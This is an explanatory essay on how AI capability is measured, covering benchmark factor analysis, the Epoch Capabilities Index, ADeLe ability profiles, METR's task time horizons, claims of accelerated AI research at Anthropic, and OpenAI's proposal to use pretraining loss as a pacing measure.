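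Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened over time. On four tests, its share of the variance in scores fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began selling models trained to reason at length. But the later group contained only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. In Zhu's data, collected in July 2026, the first component accounted for 79% of the variance. This makes a lasting decline look doubtful, though Zhu's data covered a different and wider set of tests.

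Krakauer also reports that after removing the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between five tests became negative, with an average of −0.24. The arithmetic almost guarantees this result, so it is weak evidence that strengths in one area come at the expense of another. When five tests have equal weights in the first component, the remainders after removing it must add up to zero for every model. If the remainders also vary equally, their average correlation has to be −0.25, even if nothing trades off. The pattern among the pairs is more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions still correlated positively, as did school arithmetic and coding, which suggests two smaller groups of skills.

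Missing data is another source of disagreement. Epoch filled the gaps in its table with estimates from the five most similar models. Such an estimate can't show that a model is unusually strong on a test it never took. Zhu kept only the 96 model configurations with all twelve scores, out of 421 with enough scores to be eligible. This avoids estimates, but the results may apply only to the leading models that testers chose to run on every benchmark.

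Even with the same data, the result can depend on the statistical method. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle, and an ordinary factor analysis gave one factor with 72% of the common variance. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, the count of adjustable numbers in a model. A second analysis, which assumed that size influenced every ability and that scores followed an S-shaped curve, replaced the large factor with two, with 41% and 36%. But a version with the curve and without model size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the curve probably explains most of the change. In Zhu's data, however, a similar transformation made the first factor larger.

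Despite these differences, there is good evidence that models' scores on different capability tests are correlated. A single number predicts much of a model's performance on a typical benchmark, even among models of similar age. It is harder to establish whether one underlying ability produces these correlations.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar tables of scores. In the "deep" world, the scores share a common cause, and improving one underlying ability improves everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of this work and all the scores rise anyway.

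Suppose that coding, translation and chemistry have nothing in common, and that each improves only when a developer pays for training in it. Companies with larger budgets will pay for more training in all three, so the three scores will be highly correlated across the companies' models. Factor analysis will then find a strong general factor, which reflects the size of each company's budget.

An intermediate possibility is that different tests draw on overlapping sets of small skills. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that such overlap can produce a general factor. If each test draws on a random 70% of a large pool of independent, equally important skills, any two tests will correlate at about 0.7. That is close to Epoch's figures for AI benchmarks, even though no single skill in the example is involved in every task.

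Another limitation of factor analysis is that it detects only abilities that differ between the models in the sample. The ADeLe Team, a research group that proposes a different way to evaluate AI, emphasises this point. Runners need lungs, but nearly all of them have two, so the number of lungs explains almost none of the differences in their times. Similarly, if every model in a sample can understand English grammar, grammar will not appear as a factor, however much the tests depend on it. Models may therefore have many abilities even when factor analysis finds only one factor.

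Score tables look much the same whether the link between abilities is deep or contingent, so better evidence comes from changing one thing about a model and seeing what else changes. In AI's history, training has sometimes improved one ability alone and sometimes improved many together. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, could do nothing else. But when developers trained early language models only to predict text from the web, the models improved at many language tasks that had previously required specialised systems.

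Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on models that could write code and work independently, and these models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnell and colleagues found another sign that training can affect abilities differently. Models given extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). Neither result comes from a controlled experiment, and the models differed in other ways too.

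Developers' spending may be stronger evidence against a single underlying ability. Epoch notes that developers invest heavily in specialised training data, including practice tasks for particular industries. They would have less reason to do this if general training improved every skill. But specialised practice might also improve other skills, in which case the spending would be consistent with a single underlying ability.

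Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. Outsiders can't see all of a model's training data, so it is hard for them to know what counts as unusual. Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar by adapting three tests that psychologists use to study reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks. But the picture version of the reasoning test, in which the model completes a grid of shapes, correlated at only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation for the picture test could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so it is only a possible exception.

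### What happened when Moonshot removed hacking material

Another way to test the two explanations is to remove something from a model's training. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it planned to let anyone download. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) says it did this by removing cyberattack material from training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

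Removing the material about hacking undid 9.5 points of the 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The loss was about a quarter of the gain when measured with the S-shaped curve from item response theory, on which differences near 100% count for more. The removal should have undone most of the gain if hacking were a completely separate skill that models learn only from such material, and made little difference if hacking depended entirely on general ability.

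Most of the model's large improvement in hacking therefore seems to have come from training on other tasks. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

This is evidence against an extreme contingent view, in which every ability needs its own training, but it is far from showing that one ability governs everything. Hacking and ordinary programming overlap heavily, since both involve reading code closely and working out how it might fail. Thomson's overlapping skills would therefore explain the result just as well as a single general ability. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some relevant material. A large effect on a distant skill, such as translating poetry, would be much stronger evidence for the deep explanation.

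When Moonshot removed the specialised material, the model's failure rate on the hacking test doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, so general training had not fully replaced that material. Developers can apparently weaken a model in one area without returning it to its predecessor's level, but they can't count on removing a skill just by removing the material that teaches it most directly.

In a deep world, a breakthrough in one area should soon help in others, whereas in a contingent world developers have to pay for each improvement separately. Epoch expects that capabilities could still improve broadly in a contingent world, but only while companies can afford to keep working on all of them.

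### Rating what each question demands

Factor analysis infers abilities from scores. In a method published in *Nature* in 2026, the ADeLe Team instead starts with a list of abilities and assesses how much of each a question requires. ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", covers 18 abilities, including attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences.

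The researchers rate every question on all 18 dimensions, using a written guide that describes each level of demand. A question about drug doses might need little social understanding, moderate arithmetic and a lot of medical knowledge. They give the questions to a model and plot its success rate at each level of each demand. The level at which its success rate drops off indicates how much of the corresponding ability it has, and the 18 results form an ability profile.

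The team predicted whether a model would answer a new question correctly by comparing the model's profile with the question's demands. They tested this on 15 models, using kinds of task they had not used to build the predictions. For GPT-4o, a question the model got right had an 85% chance of receiving a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. The lowest figure was 73%, for a small Llama model, and guessing would give 50%.

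The team also used the ratings to check whether 14 benchmarks test the abilities their designers intended. The best match between intended and tested abilities was 40%, and nine benchmarks had no match at all. For example, a test presented as a measure of reasoning may depend largely on knowledge. This could also explain some of the correlations between benchmarks, since tests with different names may require similar abilities.

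An ADeLe profile is less affected than the ECI by changes in the set of models. The ECI uses item response theory, so its estimate of a model's capability depends partly on which other models and benchmarks are in the data, and can shift when Epoch adds new ones. ADeLe defines its levels in advance, so adding a model does not change the ratings of old questions. However, its scale depends on the rating guide and on how consistently people or programs apply it.

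Even if a general factor explains 75% of the variance, the remaining quarter is enough for a model to be much better at some tasks than its overall score suggests. Models could therefore have only one to three abilities and still perform unevenly, although the ADeLe team argues that these claims are inconsistent. ADeLe also does not show that its 18 abilities are independent, or that exactly 18 exist. The team says that the initial list matters less than whether it produces good predictions. If the ability levels in most profiles rise together, as benchmark scores do, the profiles would also have a general factor.

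The team also says that the ECI explains and predicts less than ADeLe because it has only one dimension. But ADeLe's published results concern individual questions, while the ECI's concern average scores on whole benchmarks. A single number may be enough to predict that a model will get about 80% on an exam, yet nearly useless for predicting which questions it will get wrong.

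## Does it make sense to say that a model is twice as capable?

Even if one number per model predicts benchmark averages well, it may not support every comparison people want to make. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a news item about the non-profit research institute METR, reported that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. METR had measured something narrower, the length of the software tasks that models can complete. Whether doubling that length makes a model twice as good depends on the kind of scale used to measure capability.

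### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale only ranks things. The runner who came second in a race beat the runner who came third, but their positions don't show by how much.

On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the quantity. Celsius is an interval scale, because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. But its zero is just the freezing point of water, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36.

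A ratio scale also has a true zero, where there is none of the quantity. The Kelvin scale has one, and the two temperatures on that scale are about 293 and 283, so the warmer one is 3.5% hotter.

A claim is meaningful on a scale if it stays true when someone renumbers the scale in a way that loses no information:

| Scale | Renumbering that loses nothing | Strongest claim that survives |
|---|---|---|
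| Ordinal | any increasing function of x | A is more capable than B |
| Interval | ax + b, with a above 0 | the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C |
| Ratio | ax, with a above 0 | A is twice as capable as B |

"Twice as capable" therefore needs a ratio scale. "Improving twice as fast" needs only an interval scale, since it compares two differences.

The same exam marks can belong to different scales, depending on what they are used to measure. A mark of 6 out of 10 is 1.5 times a mark of 4 as a count of correct answers, but the marks may be only ordinal as a measure of mathematical ability. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal score 50%, 73% and 88% on an easy exam, and 5%, 12% and 27% on a hard one. Both exams rank them in the same order, but Ben's score is closer to Cal's on the easy exam and closer to Ann's on the hard one.

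### From a score to a capability

Lewis, whose essay argues that AI capability has no good scale, describes two steps between a test score and a claim about capability. The first goes from the score to what the test measures, such as skill at answering exam questions. The second goes from that skill to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics.

A ranking can be preserved through both steps even if each is only approximate. A student who does better on a decent exam is probably better at mathematics. The size of a gap is preserved only if both steps are nearly exact. This is sometimes true, since someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, but a footballer who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

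An AI system's value could depend on its score in almost any way. For an autopilot, going from 99% to 99.99% correct may matter more than all earlier progress. A system that searches for scientific breakthroughs might already provide most of the benefit at a success rate of 1%.

Lewis objects to putting a number such as "twice" on a comparison, but not to all claims about gaps. People can often tell which of two gaps is larger when the gaps differ a lot. Most would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, though nobody has a unit of democracy. Similarly, it is reasonable to say that AI improved much more between 2019 and 2025 than between two consecutive versions of one model.

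### What a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth

The ECI has an arbitrary zero and unit, so the ratio of two scores doesn't measure how many times more capable one model is than another. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and those two values set the scale for every other score. On the earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4o scored 1.77, a ratio of 1.5. In Epoch AI's later table, GPT-4o scores 128.3, which makes the ratio 1.17.

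Differences between scores can be compared more reliably than ratios. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8 on Epoch's index. Scores rose by about 4 points in the 15 months from then to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 20 in the next 14 months to GPT-5. Different anchors would change both gaps by the same factor, so the second would still be nearly five times the first. This comparison is very uncertain because Epoch's confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7. Even with perfect data, it would depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses to convert capability into benchmark scores.

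For example, if the three students' marks follow that curve, each student is exactly one unit of ability above the next, and the hard exam is three units harder than the easy one. Both exams now give the same gaps between the students, and it looks as if someone has discovered that the gaps are equal.

But suppose an analyst replaces each ability C with a strength S = e^C and each difficulty D with T = e^D. The students' strengths are then 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and with a slope of 1 the equation becomes:

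score = S / (S + T)

The gap between Ben and Cal is now 2.7 times the gap between Ann and Ben. This version still predicts exactly the same marks, so no exam results could show which version is right.

In the second version, "twice as capable" can mean having twice the S, which doubles the odds of a correct answer on every question, much as a chess player's rating translates into odds of winning. This works only if every test has the same slope, and the ECI's benchmarks have different slopes. S also measures only success at answering questions, so a model that beats another on a coding benchmark 999 times in 1,000 isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

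Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem in practice. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a graph of progress looks similar even without the sizes of the gaps between models. The way benchmarks are made is more troubling. A test on which every model scores 0% or 100% is useless for comparing them, so as models improve, designers make new tests that can distinguish among the current models and the next few.

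Item response theory can account for new benchmarks that are harder or that separate models more sharply, but only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared in the same year. Adding such tests could tilt the index towards what the new models do best and make progress look faster than it was.

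Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures. Progress sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, but not on an index based on a test called WeirdML, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch suggests this is because developers had not trained models for such conditions. Lewis suggests it is because WeirdML is a single test that stayed the same. There was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to tell which explanation is right, and Lewis calls this case against the acceleration far from conclusive.

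### How METR builds a time horizon

METR avoids some of these difficulties by measuring in hours of human work, a unit from outside AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of them as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours.

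METR then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, β is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with log h as capability and log t as difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch has to infer it from the models' scores.

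Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 1 for each doubling of task length. Its predicted success rate is 88% on one-hour tasks, 73% on two-hour tasks and 27% on eight-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Adding up small jobs doesn't lengthen a horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

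In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first measured for 2019 to 2025, it would grow slightly more than threefold.

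METR needed harder tasks because the strongest models could already do almost all of the old ones. It had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

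The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more allowance for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

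Errors that differ between short and long tasks are more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

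### Twice the hours, twice the capability?

Hours have a true zero, so a ten-hour horizon is twice a five-hour one. Calling the model twice as capable also assumes that capability is proportional to the horizon. Lewis uses two Claude models to show that this assumption gives odd results. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability, that 426-minute gain would mean a single update added more capability than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

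Those numbers are uncertain. At the bottom of the confidence interval Cotra gives, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 318 minutes and the gain only 25 minutes. But the same pattern appears in anything that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones combined. On METR's first set of tasks, the horizon rose from 114 minutes for Opus 4.1 to 289 for Opus 4.5, a gain that also exceeded all the earlier progress.

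Taking the logarithm of the time horizon removes the puzzle. Opus 4.6 is then 1.3 doublings ahead of Opus 4.5, while Opus 4.5 is more than six doublings ahead of the original GPT-4, which had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. This fits most people's impression of the models much better. But the zero on a logarithmic scale depends on the unit of time. In base 2, horizons of 8 and 64 minutes become 3 and 6, so the second model looks twice as capable. Measured in seconds, the same horizons become 8.9 and 11.9, so it looks only about a third more capable.

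Lewis suggests that the exponential curve may have more to do with people than with AI. Each equal step in difficulty seems to multiply the time a person needs for a task. An adult can recall 7 × 8 in a second but might need weeks with the textbooks to answer one question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. On METR's tasks, each additional 6% of the total score corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a steady rise in the score appears as exponential growth in hours.

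How long a task takes a human also depends heavily on who does it. METR's engineers completed some maintenance tasks on its code about ten times as fast as outside contractors. Few people would call the engineers ten times as capable, since they already knew the code.

A defender of the horizon can reply that employers pay for labour by the hour. A freelancer charges twice as much for ten hours as for five, so a model that can take on ten-hour jobs might do work worth twice as much as one limited to five-hour jobs. Lewis takes this reply seriously, and one advantage of it is that money is measured on a ratio scale.

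However, wages depend on total hours worked, while a horizon measures the length of a single task. A client pays about the same for twelve one-hour tasks as for one twelve-hour task, and a model with a one-hour horizon could attempt all twelve short ones. A longer horizon adds value mainly where work can't be split up, and the amount of such work varies by job.

The evidence on productivity also suggests a loose connection. Lewis cites METR's studies of programmers, which found, with many caveats, that AI tools slowed them down by 20% when horizons were about one hour and sped them up by about 20% when horizons were about five hours. Productivity plainly did not rise fivefold along with horizons.

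Horizons also depend on how clearly the work is defined and how easily it can be scored. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's measure with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A large gap is expected, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. A constant ratio would leave the growth rate unchanged, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. If so, the doubling time also depends on the kind of work.

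### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

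The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR compared how steeply scores rose before and after October 2025. The result depends on which models it includes and how it analyses them:

| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including recent unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without those models | about 1.7 |
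| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The second figure comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. METR also relied on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

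The claim compares two rates, so the index's arbitrary anchors don't affect it, but the index's points must be equal in size. Suppose a company's score rises from 130 to 140 in one year and to 159 in the next. Progress is then 1.9 times as fast in the second year. Another scale could treat the later 19 points as equal to the earlier 10. Every model would keep the same rank, but progress would look steady. There is no special reason to prefer that scale, but the benchmark scores alone can't rule it out.

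The tests must also measure roughly the same mix of abilities over time. If newer benchmarks favour the kinds of work that Anthropic trains its models to do, its scores will rise faster than its models' general capability. This could explain why the figure for all developers is lower, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

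Forecasters must also distinguish a faster rate of progress from a single jump, because a jump need not happen again. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

Another limit is that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its finding that progress has accelerated, because reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a program can check the answer.

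The result can be restated as Anthropic making about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. This would avoid the problem of units for a company that was catching up. If a leader took two years to get from one level to another and a follower took one, the follower was twice as fast, and the comparison requires only that the levels be in order. But no earlier model passed through the levels that the newest models have reached. Estimating how long they would have taken at the old pace means extending the earlier trend line, which again requires equal intervals.

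Time horizons provide only a partial check. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the original seven, which suggests that progress has roughly doubled in speed on a logarithmic scale. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, and in January 2026 METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Compared with that estimate, the growth of time horizons has not sped up. The task sets differ, so neither comparison is exact. Time horizons also cover models from several companies, so Anthropic's progress could have accelerated without changing the overall trend much.

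The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that one threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it might be about to meet the threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

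Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, also uses the number to estimate how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for methods, which gives a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times, and then raises the estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

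These steps magnify any error in the starting figure. With METR's low figure of 1.3 instead of 2, the same assumptions imply that methods improve 1.45 to 1.6 times as fast and that labour speeds up by only 2.1 to 2.6 times, before any adjustment for harder ideas.

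## Could a model's skill at predicting text serve as the single measure?

Capability indexes and time horizons depend on which tasks the testers choose. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed a measure that involves no tasks, which is how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied on December 4. Both published figures that AI companies normally keep secret. With these figures, readers can check fairly directly whether skill at prediction keeps pace with a model's other abilities.

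### How to calculate loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how these probabilities become a score. A tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that really did come next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

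L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ), summed over all N tokens

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to token i given all the tokens before it. L is the loss, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^L, and a lower value of either means better prediction.

Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 1/4, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/8. The negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 1/2 instead would have a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5. Testers use held-out text, which the model did not see in training, because otherwise the model could score well by memorising the text.

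A good predictor is also a good compressor. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed that storing a token with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. With the first model's probabilities, "really" takes 2 bits, "like" 1 and "chocolate" 3, for a total of 6. With the second model's probabilities, the three words take 4 bits in total.

### Pachocki's case for a common source

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He therefore thinks it is misleading to see AI as ordinary software with a separate technique for each capability, though it looks that way from a distance. On his account, progress on better compressors is the key to understanding progress in AI.

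Compressing text well plausibly takes more than a good vocabulary. A model is more likely to predict the number after "17 × 23 =" if it can multiply, and the next line of a program if it can follow what the program does. Anything that lowers the loss on varied text should then improve many skills at once. Pachocki is making a version of the common-cause claim, but he specifies the cause and how to measure it, which a factor analysis does not do.

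There is a practical argument too. Models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, whereas perplexity has been the same yardstick for years. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report on the proposal, lists the losses that Pachocki disclosed and the capabilities he connects with them. OpenAI measured them on held-out code from its own codebase. The perplexities in this table follow from the losses:

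| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Capabilities that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | useful chain-of-thought, meaning reasoning written out in steps |
| Current models | below 0.8 | 2.2 or less | large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |

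These differences look small next to the capabilities in the last column, but a large improvement on a few tokens can change the average loss only slightly. Much of any program is routine, such as closing a bracket, and even a weak model predicts it well. If only 5 tokens in every 100 require real understanding, and a new model raises the probability of the right answer on those from 1/100 to 1/2, its loss falls by about 0.2, which is nearly the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and the newer model.

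Pachocki expects further field-changing capabilities when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them today. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The entries in the last column are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Pachocki matched capabilities to losses after the fact, using a handful of models released in sequence. Any quantity that changed steadily between 2022 and 2026 would line up with the same milestones.

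### The limits OpenAI wants

Pachocki's proposal came out of OpenAI's experience with mathematics. Soon after the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-unsolved problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and that methods for aligning and monitoring models would hardly keep up.

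He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not go past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone, and then the next limit would apply. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read a model's written reasoning.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the post as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the field would agree on common limits. About a week later, he and Greg Brockman called for limits on what models can do. A limit on loss would achieve this only if loss closely tracks ability.

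Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses in the measure. Loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do, and equal reductions in loss may not be equal gains in skill. Each company also measures loss on its own data, so OpenAI's 0.76 can't be compared with a figure from Google. Every text contains some things that no model could predict, such as a random password, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.3, the same step removes about a sixth.

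A model's loss also depends on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 2.08. Another splits it into "choco", with a probability of 1/8, and "late", which it then predicts with certainty. The second model's average loss per token is 1.04, although both models are equally good at predicting the word. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its method of dividing text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published losses may not be adjusted for this.

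### Why loss has fallen faster since early 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It plots the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

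The exact multiple is uncertain. METR left an unreleased internal model out of the fit, and the second line covers less than a year. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it.

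The multiple is partly due to how little OpenAI's loss had changed before 2026. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this account is right, much of the sudden fall is a backlog of ordinary progress, and it is weak evidence of how fast loss will fall in 2027.

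Anthropic's data gives this explanation some support. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. A company that had not stalled would have less to catch up on. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared.

### Four models that separate loss from capability

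In his reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan compared the losses that OpenAI had published with the same models' scores on Anthropic's index, the AECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, both report the figures:

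| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before they answer. Both models have almost the same loss as GPT-4o, but o3 scores 22 points higher. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

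Pachocki could accept all of these cases, since he says that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically improves capabilities without lowering perplexity. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge. If he is right, loss measures the knowledge a model gains in pretraining, and two models with the same knowledge can differ in how well their developers have made it usable.

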